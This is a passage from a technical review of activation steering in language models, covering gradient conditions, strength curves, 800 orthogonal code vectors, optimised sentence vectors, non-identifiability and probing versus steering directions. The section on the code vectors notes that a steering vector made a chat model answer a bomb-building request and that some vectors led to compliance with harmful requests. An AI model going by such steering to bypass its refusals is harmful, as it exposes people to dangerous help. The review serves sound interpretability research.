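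Billa explains the result by the direct route. If the output step is roughly linear, adding d changes the scores by what the output step gives for d alone. The odd-even family fits this explanation. Its accessibility was moderate, at 0.27, but steering hardly worked, and applying the output step to its direction ranked "odd" below 13,000th place. Steering can also fail when the activation contains the information. A simple classifier could tell the answers apart more than 93% of the time at every layer of Gemma 2 2B, yet pushes at early layers had no effect.

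When Billa tried to turn London into Paris at the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, the completions did not change. At layer 22 of 26, the model continued "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France". The failure at the middle layer looks hard to reconcile with Golden Gate Claude, which Anthropic steered at a middle layer. Billa suggests, but does not test, that SAE features can draw on information that is present at middle layers in nonlinear form. The size of the push may also matter. In the London example, Billa added the difference between two averages without scaling it up, whereas Anthropic clamped its feature at 10 times the highest value observed.

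All of Billa's directions came from activations on the concept itself. The study therefore helps predict which concepts steering will work for, but it can't show whether a direction that steers towards a concept is the model's own representation of it.

### How the text keeps the topic going

Billa's main tests measure the probability of one word. In a longer answer, each word the model writes becomes part of the input for the next, so one mention of a bridge makes further mentions more likely even without any push.

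Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, measured how steering and context combine. They asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct whether it would say certain statements, after showing it up to 128 example exchanges in which the answers fitted a persona, such as a narcissist. At the same time, they steered the model towards or away from that persona. The logarithm of the odds of an answer that fitted the persona closely followed

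log odds = a·m + b + γN^(1−k)

where m is the steering strength, N is the number of examples, and a, b, γ and k are fitted constants. On strengths left out of the fitting, the formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the observed probabilities. Steering and context add up in this formula, so a steered model needs fewer examples before its behaviour flips, and near the threshold a small change in either can have a large effect.

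Bigelow and colleagues derive the formula by assuming that the model represents concepts as directions. They note that the vectors used in practice are not the true concept directions, which is one reason they fit the constant a to the data. This constant plays much the same role as g · d in the gradient condition. A good fit does not show that the model represents the persona along the steering vector.

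Words the model has written should count as context in a similar way to the examples the researchers wrote. Suppose that the log odds of a sentence being about bridges are −5, a probability of about 0.7%. The chance of at least one such sentence in 20 is then about 13%. A push that adds 2 nats raises the probability per sentence to 4.7% and the chance over 20 sentences to about 62%. If the first mention then adds another 3 nats, every later sentence has an even chance of being about bridges. These numbers are invented, but they show how a modest push on each sentence could lead to an answer mostly about one subject.

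There is some direct evidence that the words themselves produce part of the effect. When Sinii and colleagues started the answer with "To" and left the model unsteered, accuracy rose by 10 to 11 percentage points, about three quarters of the gain from the last-layer vector. An answer can begin with "To" because of steering, a prompt or chance.

Short pushes can also have long effects. In *One Token Can Be Enough*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) steered four models on five tasks, starting at the last token of the prompt and stopping after one or five tokens. This often kept much of the effect of steering the whole answer and did less harm to the models' other abilities. In one example, a push at a single token made the model begin with "Sorry", and it then refused the request without further steering. In other tests, an early push affected how the model formatted its final answer after reasoning. Zhu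 and Zhu note that the push could act through the words already written or through a lasting change in the model's internal state, and that their experiments do not distinguish the two.

*VERS* (2026) tests whether steering influences later tokens through the text it produces or through the model's altered stored states. It steered a reasoning model at paragraph breaks to make it express less doubt, and kept 789 of the resulting answers, about 1.9 million tokens. It then ran the same words through the model with and without steering. Steering could affect the tokens between breaks only through the stored states of earlier tokens. For these tokens, the ratio between the two runs had a median of 1.00, and 99.1% of the ratios were between 0.8 and 1.2. The altered states therefore had little effect when the words were fixed, which suggests that steering works mainly through the text it produces,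 at least when only 3% to 5% of tokens are steered.

The 2025 survey *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* reports that steering weakens over the course of an answer and that steering at every step generally works better than steering only the first token. The original prompt is also part of the context, and it pulls the answer back toward its subject, as when Golden Gate Claude broke off and tried to return to apple pie. Someone with access to a steered model could measure how much of the effect comes from the text already written by giving the first steered paragraph to the unsteered model and counting how often the topic comes up in what follows.

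### How the effect changes with strength

If the log odds rise linearly as the push gets stronger, the probability follows an S-shaped curve that rises slowly at first, then steeply, then levels off as it approaches 1. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that a topic's total probability has this shape in a simplified model where each concept is a set of words and training has worked perfectly. They also derive two less obvious curves.

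As the steering strength increases, the probability of most words rises to a peak and then falls, because a few words that the direction promotes even more overtake them. Words outside the target concept peak earlier than words inside it, so there is a range of strengths where the topic is prominent and the vocabulary is still varied. The model's error in predicting ordinary text is lowest at zero strength and at first grows with the square of the strength, so even a small push either way makes a perfectly trained model slightly worse overall.

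Tests on 11 language models and 12 concepts mostly agreed with the theory, though less well for pushes at early layers. At very high strength, the favoured words usually matched the concept, such as "horrifying" and "destruction" for evil, and "algebra" and "Pythagorean" for maths. For lying, they included "thieves" and "truth", which relate to the subject but aren't lies. A push that favours such words steers the model toward the topic of lying, but counting related words can't show whether it also makes the model lie.

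The researchers had this kind of problem with the concept "evil". They asked another language model, Gemma 3 12B, to judge whether each steered answer expressed the concept, and told it that any related word was enough. For Gemma 3 1B, the share of "evil" answers rose at low strength, dipped and rose again, although the theory predicts a single S-shaped rise. The researchers read the answers and found that the early rise came from words such as "cold" and "sad". Most of it disappeared when they rewrote the judge's instructions to require malicious harm or cruelty and gave sadness and gloom as examples of what not to count.

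At those low strengths, the direction pushed the text toward gloomy topics, and the first judge would have scored that text as evil. Only the curve's odd shape revealed the mistake. An experimenter who had tried one low strength and used the first judge would have reported a success. The same risk applies to any feature whose label is close in meaning to others, and it is greater when the judge is given the label in advance and accepts loose matches.

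### Where the linear account fails

The gradient condition describes only the first small step of a push. For a push of any size, the exact change in log-probability is the integral of g · d along the path from h to h + αd, with g recomputed at each point. The product g · d can shrink, grow or change sign as the activation moves, so a direction that does nothing at first may work at high strength, possibly by engaging later layers in a way that ordinary text does not.

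The gradient also differs from prompt to prompt. In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) computed the difference in activation between each prompt and a version of it that asked for the concept. The similarity of two prompts' differences had almost no correlation (−0.034) with the similarity of the steering strengths they needed. They attribute this to concepts that overlap in activation space and mix in different proportions in each prompt. The average of g · d over many prompts can be clearly positive even when the push fails on many of them.

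Strong pushes also move activations away from the region that the later layers were trained on. *Why Steering Works* (2026) models this with a factor that shrinks as the push grows and the later layers process the activation less reliably. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports a matching pattern in measured behaviour, where the strength of a persona in the answers rose with steering strength, peaked at low to moderate values and then fell, while coherence dropped throughout. A simple S-shaped curve would not include this fall, which happens because incoherent text eventually stops expressing anything, including the persona.

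At extreme steering strengths, the prompt stops affecting the output. Later layers normalise their inputs, so what they add to the stream stays limited however long the push is. If an activation has length 15 and a push at right angles to it has length 150, the push accounts for 99% of the squared length of their sum. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that, as the strength grows without limit, the scores approach those that the output step gives for the normalised steering direction alone. In that limit, every prompt gets the same next-word probabilities, and only the direct route determines which words are most likely. For Louapre's feature, the resulting text would not be about the Eiffel Tower.

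## Many different directions that produce the same behaviour

The gradient condition is easy to meet, so pushing a model along many different directions should produce much the same behaviour. In an extreme case, Jacob G-W (2024), in *I found >800 orthogonal "write code" steering vectors*, reported more than 800 orthogonal (mutually perpendicular) vectors that each made a small chat model write computer code. If the model represents code along a single direction, at most one of these vectors can point that way, and the rest make the model write code even though they point elsewhere.

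### The 800 code vectors

Jacob G-W began with a vector θ₀ that made Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat answer in Python, even when asked how to build a bomb, which it would normally refuse to answer. The vector came from MELBO, an existing method that searches for vectors of a fixed length that change a model's later activations as much as possible. It had a length of 7, and Jacob G-W added it at layer 8, to activations made up of 2,048 numbers.

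An optimisation then produced the other vectors one at a time. Let m(θ) be the layer-16 activation, averaged over the tokens of a prompt, when the experimenter adds θ at layer 8. Gradient descent adjusted θ to bring m(θ) as close as possible to m(θ₀). After every step, the program removed whatever part of θ lay along θ₀ or any earlier vector θⱼ:

θ ← θ − Σⱼ (θ · θⱼ / ‖θⱼ‖²) θⱼ

The search was therefore looking for new vectors that produced a behaviour already found. It found 1,558 before their lengths shrank to zero. Up to the 800s, most of them led to code, usually in Python but sometimes in what looked like JavaScript. From about the 1,030th, most led to a refusal or to compliance with the harmful request, and from about the 1,300th nearly all led to a refusal. The code vectors also produced code on prompts not used in the optimisation.

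The new vectors had a length of about 20, compared with 7 for the original. When Jacob G-W shrank some of them to a length of 7, the model refused as usual. The average of the first two new vectors produced code on some runs and a refusal on others, and the average of the first 20 produced only a refusal.

A commenter on the post pointed out that averaging also shortens the vectors. The average of n orthogonal vectors of length a has length a/√n, so eight vectors of length 20 average to a vector of length about 7. Jacob G-W then multiplied the averages by √n to restore their length, and the model wrote code again. The rescaled averages worked less reliably for the study's other three behaviours, which were speaking as an alien species, setting science problems and complying with harmful requests.

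Jacob G-W considered two explanations. The model might store a common concept such as code redundantly, so that it can use whichever direction interferes least with its other concepts. Or the vectors might be adversarial, meaning that they are activations that ordinary text never produces but that happen to have the right effect on later layers. If storage were redundant, common concepts should have more vectors than rare ones, and an early comparison of next-word probabilities seemed to support this. But after reading more of the outputs, Jacob G-W concluded that the alien persona and the science problems also had about 800 vectors each. Aliens answering questions must be far rarer in training text than code, so the similar counts weigh against redundant storage.

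The new vectors are longer, which fits the adversarial explanation but is not conclusive, because the search did not penalise length and may have missed shorter solutions. Jacob G-W proposed testing this directly by letting the unsteered model write code and measuring whether any of the vectors are strongly present in its activations.

### How many orthogonal directions one gradient allows

A short calculation shows how many orthogonal directions can raise the probability of code through the same gradient g. For orthogonal unit vectors d₁ to dₙ, the squared parts of g along each of them cannot add up to more than the whole:

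(g · d₁)² + … + (g · dₙ)² ≤ ‖g‖²

If every vector has a cosine of at least c with g, each term on the left is at least c²‖g‖². Therefore nc² ≤ 1, or

n ≤ 1/c²

Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) proved this bound in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* and showed how to construct a set of vectors that reaches it, provided the space has enough dimensions. At a cosine of 0.3, the bound allows at most 11 orthogonal vectors, or 12 if their dot products can be as large as 0.01. For 800 orthogonal vectors, the cosine can be at most 1/√800, or about 0.035.

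That is a very weak alignment, not far above the cosine of about 0.022 typical of a random direction in 2,048 dimensions. A code vector at the limit could still have a sizeable effect because it is long. To first order, a vector of length 20 with a cosine of 0.035 raises the log-probability as much as a vector of length 7 with a cosine of 0.1. If the linear account were complete, the model could have a single direction for code, close to the gradient, and each of the 800 vectors would have a small component along it.

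A linear account can't fully explain the results, because it wrongly predicts what happens when the vectors are averaged. In a linear account, the effect of an average equals the average of the effects, so the average of the first 20 vectors should have worked as well as a typical one of them. The average is shorter, but only because the unrelated parts cancel, while the parts along the gradient remain. Yet the model refused when steered with the average. The push seems to work only if it is long enough, which suggests a threshold somewhere in the later layers. The bound on how many directions can work holds for small pushes, and may not apply to a push of length 20.

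Tramèr and colleagues had used the bound to study image classifiers. They looked for small changes to a picture of a handwritten digit that would make a network misread it, and for one network they found an average of 44 orthogonal changes per picture. Of the random changes they drew from the space spanned by these, 99% also fooled the network. The rescaled averages of code vectors behave similarly, since new mixtures of working vectors also work. Finding 44 directions that fool the classifier doesn't show that it represents the wrong digit separately along each one.

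### Many ways into one later state

Another commenter steered the model with each code vector in turn on the harmless question "How do I feed the cat?" and compared the resulting activations at layer 16. These activations were nearly parallel, although the vectors were orthogonal at layer 8. The shared prompt does not account for this, because random vectors at layer 8 gave much lower similarities. The similarity was lower for the last code vectors in the series, which also often failed to produce code.

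Some of this agreement is by design, because the search rewarded vectors for matching the original's effect at layer 16. But the match also held when the commenter used a different prompt. The layers between 8 and 16 are nonlinear, so they can turn perpendicular inputs into nearly identical outputs. The model may well have one representation of "write code" at layer 16 that steering in many different directions at layer 8 can trigger. The reasoning vectors of Sinii and colleagues similarly converged by the end of the model.

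If this is right, a label such as "code" might be correct for a direction at layer 16 but wrong for most of the layer-8 vectors that activate it. Adding any of those vectors would still steer the model toward writing about code. We can't tell from the output which of them, if any, activates the layer-16 direction when the model processes ordinary text about code.

Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Steer, Steering to See*, found several orthogonal solutions without training any of them to reproduce another's later activations. They started with a model that reinforcement learning had made better at a task. They then trained a set of vectors, one at each steered layer, to make the original model imitate the improved one. Next, they trained a second set orthogonal to the first at every layer, then a third, and so on. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model on science questions, the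 first set reached 67.5% accuracy and the eighth reached 62.0%.

When Cai and colleagues changed how they trained the improved model, they still found similar directions in broadly the same order. Finding a direction again in a second experiment makes it less likely to be an accident of training, but other directions can produce the same behaviour.

### Vectors optimised to produce a chosen sentence

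A model that writes a lot of code plausibly represents code somewhere. It is much harder to believe that it has a direction in reserve for each sentence in a newspaper, yet a vector can make it produce one. Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022), in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, worked with the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 12 layers and activations of 768 numbers. For each target sentence x₁, …, x_T, they left the model unchanged and searched for the vector z that maximises

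Σₜ log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, z)

The researchers then gave the model only a start marker and the vector, and let it write. They scored the output with BLEU, a measure of overlapping word sequences on which an exact copy scores 100. The original sentences came from film dialogue, books, news and Wikipedia.

| Where the vector enters | At which tokens | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Input embeddings | All | 34.0 |
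| Layer 6, after attention | All | 100.0 |
| Layer 6, after attention | First only | 99.8 |
| Layer 7, after the MLP | First only | 99.3 |
| Just before the output step | All | 6.7 |

Steering failed just before the output step because a fixed vector there favours the same words at every position, while a sentence needs different words in a particular order. In the middle of the model, adding a vector at the first token was enough, because the remaining layers and the words already written could turn its effect into a sequence.

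The model's knowledge of language also helped. Recovery was best for sentences from books, worse for the same sentences with their tokens shuffled, and worst for random tokens. Subramani and colleagues conclude that the vectors do not simply store the text. They take their results as evidence that the model already contains the information needed to produce a sentence. That is reasonable if the information is vocabulary, grammar and common phrases, but it doesn't follow that the model represented each target sentence along the vector the search found.

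Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, trained a single vector and placed it before the text as if it were an extra input token. With such a vector, Llama 3.1 8B could reproduce up to 1,568 tokens of a book or 792 tokens of randomly chosen words, with at least 99% of tokens correct. The model can't have already had a representation of a particular list of random words, so the optimisation must have put the list into the vector. Unlike a steering vector, this vector is an input and isn't added to the residual stream, but in both cases a search finds numbers that make an unchanged model produce a chosen output.

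The two studies differ on how far apart the solutions lie. Subramani and colleagues searched from eight random starting points for each of 64 sentences from books. All eight vectors worked for 63 of the sentences, and vectors for the same sentence lay close together. The average of a sentence's vectors also worked, with a BLEU of 99.4, whereas averages of the code vectors failed until Jacob G-W rescaled them. *Exploring the Hidden Capacity of LLMs for One-Step Text Generation* (2025) notes that Kuratov and colleagues' vectors for the same text often ended up far apart when trained from different starting points. Neither search required its solutions to be orthogonal, so the close clusters in GPT-2 do not rule out other solutions elsewhere.

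These results weaken the inference from steering to representation, especially for vectors optimised to produce an output. An SAE feature's direction is not selected for its effect on the output, so if the feature steers as its label predicts, the connection is less likely to be accidental than it would be for an optimised vector.

### The non-identifiability argument

Venkatesh and Kurapath state the general problem as a theorem. A quantity is identifiable if enough observations would single out its value, and they argue that a steering vector is not. Let o(h) be the list of scores that the model gives to every word in its vocabulary when the activation is h. For a small push along a vector v,

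o(h + αv) ≈ o(h) + αJv

where J, the Jacobian, is the matrix of rates at which each score changes with each number in the activation. Suppose that some vector v₀ has no effect on any score, so that Jv₀ = 0. Then for any number β,

J(v + βv₀) = Jv + βJv₀ = Jv

The vectors v and v + βv₀ point in different directions but change the scores equally, and infinitely many vectors have this same effect. The set of all such v₀ is the null space of J. More data would not reveal a direction that has no effect on the output for any prompt.

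The algebra is right, but it doesn't establish how large the null space is. J has a row for every word in the vocabulary and a column for every number in the activation. With tens of thousands of rows and a few thousand columns, its null space could contain only zero. J also changes from prompt to prompt, so v₀ must lie in the null space for every prompt to leave the output unchanged in general. Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that many directions have such small effects that they can count as null. The equality is then approximate, and experiments have to show how close it is.

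We can also conclude less about labels from the theorem than from the code vectors, because v + βv₀ still contains all of v. The model could represent politeness along exactly one direction, v, and adding something irrelevant to v would still produce polite text. The theorem shows that we cannot tell v from v plus the irrelevant part using the output alone. The code vectors share no common part, so this explanation does not apply to them.

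### Five traits in two models

Venkatesh and Kurapath tested the idea on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen2.5 3B Instruct, steering at the middle layer of each. The five traits were formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. Other language models scored each answer for the trait from 0 to 1. The researchers compared answers steered with v to answers steered with v plus a random vector orthogonal to v. They compared the scores using Cohen's effect size, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the scores' standard deviation, and treated anything below 0.2 as negligible.

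With ten random vectors per trait and 100 test prompts, the average effect sizes ranged from 0.06 to 0.19. If the scores are independent, two identical conditions with 100 prompts each would give an average of about 0.11 by chance, so most of these results are close to chance. In a larger test with 50 random vectors per trait, seven of the ten averages were below 0.2. The other three, sentiment in both models and politeness in Llama, were between 0.24 and 0.29.

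On one set of prompts, the effect size for truthfulness and agreeableness was about 0.7, which is not small. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute this to the classifiers' higher variance on such complex traits. But the effect size is the difference divided by the scores' spread, so higher variance would normally make it smaller for a given difference. A small number of prompts could produce such a value by chance, or the added vectors may really have changed these traits.

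Venkatesh and Kurapath also compared v with a vector found by a different method, the first principal component, which is the direction along which the activations vary most. The cosines ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, and all the effect sizes were below 0.27. For sentiment in Llama, the cosine was −0.54 and the effect size was 0.19. They describe this pair as pointing in nearly opposite directions, although the angle is about 123 degrees.

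This is the most surprising pair in the study. The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so the same calculation could have returned the opposite vector and a cosine of +0.54. But the researchers had to choose one sign for steering, and if v makes sentiment more positive, we would expect a vector that points partly against v to make it less positive. Similar scores could mean that the later layers respond very nonlinearly, or that neither vector moved the sentiment score much.

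Different methods of making a steering vector for the same purpose can produce different directions. *Predicting Steering Vectors and Adapter Weights for Few-Shot Author-Style Transfer* (2026) compared manually extracted and learned vectors for imitating an author's style. At the three layers measured, the average cosine similarity between the two kinds of vector was between −0.03 and −0.05, about what unrelated vectors would have. This is evidence against a single style direction only to the extent that both kinds change the style equally well.

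### Is the rest of the space really inert?

Venkatesh and Kurapath estimate that the null space takes up 94% of Llama's activation space and 86% of Qwen's. They did not compute this from the Jacobian. They collected activations from 200 prompts and counted the directions along which these varied by more than a small threshold. At the middle layers there were 59 such directions in Llama and 127 in Qwen, and they counted the rest as inert. (Their own formula, applied to 59 directions out of 4,096, gives 98.6%. The published percentages match a division by 1,000.)

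The method measures where activations vary, but the proof is about which changes affect the output. Steering along a direction could have a strong effect even if ordinary activations hardly vary along it. The sample is also small. If each prompt contributes one activation, 200 prompts can show variation along at most 199 directions, so at least 95% of Llama's activation space would show no variation, even if changes there affected the output. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they have not verified that their estimate matches the null space of the Jacobian.

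In Cai and colleagues' experiments, the steering vectors that worked had only 1% to 2% of their squared length in the tenth of the dimensions where activations vary most, compared with about 10% for random vectors. When the researchers confined the vectors to the 30% of dimensions with the most variation, steering no longer recovered the gain. The directions that worked in their models therefore lay mainly where activations vary little, and an estimate based on the high-variance dimensions would miss them. Most low-variance directions may still do little, even if some of them matter for steering. In a separate experiment on GPT-2, a commenter on the code-vector post found that uniformly random pushes had much less effect than random pushes with the same pattern of variation as real activations.

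Venkatesh and Kurapath also measured the output scores directly, and by this measure the added vectors seem to have a considerable effect. The table gives the distance between two lists of next-word scores. "Steering" compares the steered model with the unsteered one, and "added vector" is how much further the scores moved when the researchers added an orthogonal vector as long as v.

| Trait | Qwen: steering | Qwen: added vector | Llama: steering | Llama: added vector |
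|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formality | 43.7 | 40.9 | 119.1 | 64.4 |
| Sentiment | 67.6 | 62.8 | 87.7 | 61.8 |
| Truthfulness | 113.1 | 118.2 | 206.0 | 121.3 |
| Politeness | 53.1 | 53.0 | 116.9 | 98.7 |
| Agreeableness | 75.7 | 64.6 | 120.0 | 85.0 |

In Qwen, the added vector moved the scores almost as far as steering did, and slightly further for truthfulness. In Llama, it moved them 54% to 84% as far. A vector in the null space would not have moved the scores in either model.

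The paper draws the opposite conclusion from another comparison. Replacing v with a random vector of the same length changed the scores more than adding an orthogonal vector to v did. For formality in Qwen, the distances were 57.8 and 40.9, a ratio of 0.71. But replacing v removes its effect as well as adding a new one. If the two effects are perpendicular, the distance should be √(43.7² + 40.9²) by Pythagoras's theorem, or about 60, which is close to the measured 57.8. The same calculation for formality in Llama gives 135, and the measured distance was 137. The ratio should therefore be well below 1 even if the added vector is as disruptive as any other.

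A change that raises every token's score equally adds to these distances without changing any probability. The distances also sum changes across the whole vocabulary. Qwen has about 150,000 tokens, so a distance of 43.7 corresponds to a typical change of only about 0.11 per score, although a few scores may have changed much more. Steering may also have been weak in some of these tests, and two weak interventions would get similar formality scores whether or not they did the same thing.

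A formality classifier reduces an answer to one number, and answers that differ in content, length and wording can get the same one. Two vectors with matching scores may therefore differ considerably in their effects on everything except formality. A sharper comparison would use steering strengths at which v clearly changes formality, and compare the full next-word distributions as well as the classifier scores. Computing the Jacobian on a varied set of prompts would show which directions don't affect the output.

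## Why the best direction for detecting a concept is not the best for changing it

A researcher can read along a direction w by computing the score

w · h = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + …

and taking a high score as a sign that a concept is present. Researchers call a direction that serves this purpose a probe. A researcher can also write along a direction d by replacing h with h + αd, which is steering. It is common to use one vector for both, for instance by training a probe for truthfulness and then adding it to the activations to make the model more truthful. But a probe has to tell texts apart despite everything else that varies between them, while a steering direction has to change something that later layers respond to. The best vector for one job can be a poor choice for the other, even when both concern the same concept.

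### The mean difference and the Fisher discriminant

Suppose the average activation is μ₁ for texts with a concept and μ₀ for texts without it. The mean difference is m = μ₁ − μ₀. If we score each activation by its dot product with a unit vector w, the average scores of the two groups differ by w · m, which is largest when w points along m. Steering vectors are usually computed from this mean difference.

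A large gap between averages doesn't guarantee a good probe, because the scores also vary within each group. If both groups have the covariance matrix Σ, the variance of the scores within a group is wᵀΣw. A sensible probe makes the squared gap large compared with this variance:

J(w) = (w · m)² / wᵀΣw

Setting the derivative of J to zero shows that Σw must be proportional to m, so the best choice is

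w ∝ Σ⁻¹m

The direction Σ⁻¹m is the Fisher discriminant. Multiplying m by Σ⁻¹ shrinks the parts of m along directions where activations vary a lot within each group and enlarges the parts along directions where they vary little. If the activations in each group follow a normal distribution with the same covariance, no score separates the groups better than the projection onto this direction.

### An example with correlated noise

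*On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) gives a two-dimensional example from brain recordings that applies equally to activations. The group means are (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0). Within each group, the first coordinate has a variance of 1.02, the second has a variance of 0.15, and their covariance is −0.30. The difference between the means is (3, 0), and the formula above gives a Fisher discriminant proportional to (1, 2), about 63 degrees away from it.

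| Direction | Gap between averages | Standard deviation within a group | Errors at the midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the mean difference | 3 | 1.01 | 6.9% |
| (1, 2), the Fisher discriminant | 3 | 0.65 | 1.0% |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0.39 | 50% |

The second number carries no information about the concept, yet the best detector gives it twice the weight of the first. It helps because its noise tends to have the opposite sign to the first number's noise, so adding the two numbers cancels some of the noise.

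Steering with a push of length 3 along (1, 0) moves the average of one group exactly onto the average of the other. Moving the first number by 3 along (1, 2) takes a push of length 6.7, which also moves the second number by 6. That shift in the second number is more than 15 standard deviations, far outside anything in the data.

### Filters and patterns

Haufe and colleagues call the detector a filter, and they call the direction along which the signal appears in the data a pattern. For a single filter w, the pattern is

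a ∝ Σₕw

where Σₕ is the covariance of all the data, with both groups together. In the example with equal groups, multiplying (1, 2) by this matrix gives (2.67, 0), which points along the mean difference as it should. Their simplest case has one sensor that picks up a brain signal plus the heartbeat, and another that picks up only the heartbeat. The best filter subtracts the second sensor from the first, so it weights both equally, although the second contains no brain signal. A surgeon who used filter weights to decide where to cut, they warn, could remove the wrong tissue.

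The effect of steering also depends on the gradient g. If the later layers of a model used only the first number in the example, g would point along (1, 0), and a push along the detector would have 45% of the effect of an equally long push along the mean difference. If they used the same filter as the best detector, g would point along (1, 2), and the push along the mean difference would have 45% of the effect of the push along the detector. We need to steer real models to find out which case holds.

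### Probing and steering in three models

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, ran this comparison on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B, in versions trained to follow instructions. For truthfulness, they used the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, a benchmark that supplies true and false answers to each question. For sentiment, they used 2,000 Yelp reviews, half of them positive. They tested a continuous family of directions:

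w(λ) ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹m

Here I is the identity matrix. When λ is large, λI outweighs Σ and the direction approaches the mean difference. When λ is small, the covariance has nearly its full effect. Sadeghi and Becker express λ in units of τ, the average variance per dimension within a group. In the two-dimensional example, the angle to the mean difference falls from 63 degrees at λ = 0 to 22 degrees at λ = τ and 3 degrees at λ = 10τ. For the real models, they had fewer examples than dimensions, so Σ had no inverse and the small-λ end of the family was not quite the Fisher discriminant.

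A direction could appear to steer well just because it disturbs the model more. To control for this, the researchers measured how much each push changed the next-word probabilities after 200 neutral sentences, then compared directions at strengths where this side effect was equally small. The matched value, an average Kullback–Leibler divergence, was between 0.0013 and 0.0028 nats, depending on the model and concept. These pushes are gentle compared with the clamp behind Golden Gate Claude.

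For truthfulness, the steering effect was the change in the log-probability of the true answer relative to the most likely false one. For sentiment, the prompt was the first 24 words of a review followed by "Overall, the experience was". The effect was the change in the log odds of eight positive words against eight negative ones.

In all six combinations of model and concept, probing worked best near λ = τ. There, a random text with the concept scored higher than a random text without it 96% to 98% of the time, compared with 60% to 89% along the mean difference and 50% by chance. Steering worked best much closer to the mean difference, at λ between 10τ and 316τ.

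The table below gives steering effects as multiples of the mean difference's effect. Because the main experiment used different texts for probing and steering, Sadeghi and Becker ran a second experiment with matched texts.

| Concept and model | Direction at λ = τ, main | Direction at λ = τ, matched | Best steering direction, main | Best steering direction, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, Llama | 0.21 | 0.29 | 1.01 | 1.04 |
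| Truthfulness, Qwen | 0.25 | 0.19 | 1.10 | 1.08 |
| Truthfulness, Gemma | 0.64 | 1.30 | 1.07 | 1.87 |
| Sentiment, Llama | 0.76 | 0.22 | 1.31 | 1.03 |
| Sentiment, Qwen | 0.79 | 0.34 | 1.56 | 1.31 |
| Sentiment, Gemma | 1.00 | 0.54 | 1.27 | 0.99 |

In the main experiment, an intermediate direction steered sentiment 27% to 56% more strongly than the mean difference. With matched texts, this gain vanished in Llama and Gemma and shrank to 31% in Qwen. Matching also shortened the reviews the probe read from 120 words to 24, so we can't be sure which change was responsible. Gemma's large ratios for truthfulness with matched texts mostly reflect weaker steering by the mean difference, whose effect fell from 0.56 to 0.19 nats when the researchers removed an instruction from the prompt. The best probing and steering directions still lay in different parts of the family in all six matched cases.

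Sadeghi and Becker then repeated the main experiment at ten depths in each model, with six directions instead of fourteen. The best steering directions lay further towards the mean difference than the best probes in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. The exception was truthfulness at layer 4 of Llama, where the mean difference didn't steer at all. The two sets of best directions overlapped in four of the 59 cases, which their rule allows. Layers of the same model are far from independent tests, but such a consistent result is hard to attribute to an unlucky choice of layer.

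As a probe, Gemma's mean difference ranked texts correctly only 60% of the time for truthfulness and 63% for sentiment, yet adding it clearly changed both behaviours. Anyone who tried to label this direction from the texts that score highest along it would probably fail. The same effect may explain why Templeton and colleagues could not interpret the top texts for the directions they built from differences of averages.

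Sadeghi and Becker also tested the explanation that only the part of a push along the mean difference affects the behaviour. Its predictions correlated with the measured curves at 0.91 to 1.00. It underestimated the effect of the intermediate directions on sentiment in Llama and Qwen, so other parts of the push must matter there too. In terms of the gradient condition, the gradient for truthfulness seems to lie closer to the mean difference than to the best probe.

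The gap was smaller for a third concept, whether the model would fail to answer a factual question correctly. Steering towards "unknown" made the models reply "I don't know" more often. On questions that Llama had answered wrongly and inconsistently, the mean difference raised the share of such replies by 44 percentage points and the probe raised it by 32. In Qwen, the figures were 30 and 28, and in Gemma both were 18. An accurate probe can evidently steer well too, but its accuracy doesn't guarantee this.

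Other studies report larger gaps in both directions. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) cites work on clinical triage in which distinguishing hazardous cases from a model's activations scored 98% on the same ranking measure, but four kinds of intervention failed to exploit this. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) found the reverse with vectors that make a model perform a task. Some steered the model with more than 90% accuracy, but applying the model's output step to them gave incoherent lists of words. In five of ten such cases, a small nonlinear network could recover the information that the output step had failed to decode.

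### The causal inner product

These comparisons use ordinary angles and lengths, which may not be the right geometry. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) studies the output step, where a word y with stored vector u(y) gets the score h · u(y) from the final activation h. If we multiply every word vector by an invertible matrix A and every final activation by the transpose of A's inverse, all these scores stay the same. The probabilities are then also unchanged, so training does not favor either version. But the angles between word vectors and between activations can change.

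Reading directions change in the same way as word vectors, while writing directions change in the same way as activations. Sadeghi and Becker saw the effect of this difference when they transferred directions between models with linear maps fitted on neutral text. A steering direction moves from model A to model B through the map from A to B, but a probe needs the transpose of the map from B to A. With the correct rule, probes kept 81% to 91% of their above-chance performance, but probes transferred into Gemma with the steering rule kept at most 17%. Mean differences transferred with the correct rule kept 44% to 93% of their steering effect.

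Park and colleagues look for a geometry in which the two kinds of direction coincide. They define a concept by pairs of words that differ only in that concept, such as "king" and "queen", or "man" and "woman". If the differences between their vectors all point the same way, the shared direction r is a reading direction, because

log [P(queen) / P(king)] = h · (u(queen) − u(king))

is a positive multiple of h · r. Adding αd changes it by the same multiple of α(d · r).

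A clean writing direction should also leave unrelated concepts alone. Park and colleagues call two concepts causally separable if each can vary freely without the other, like gender and language in "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine". If r′ is the reading direction of a separable concept, a writing direction d has to satisfy

d · r > 0 and d · r′ = 0

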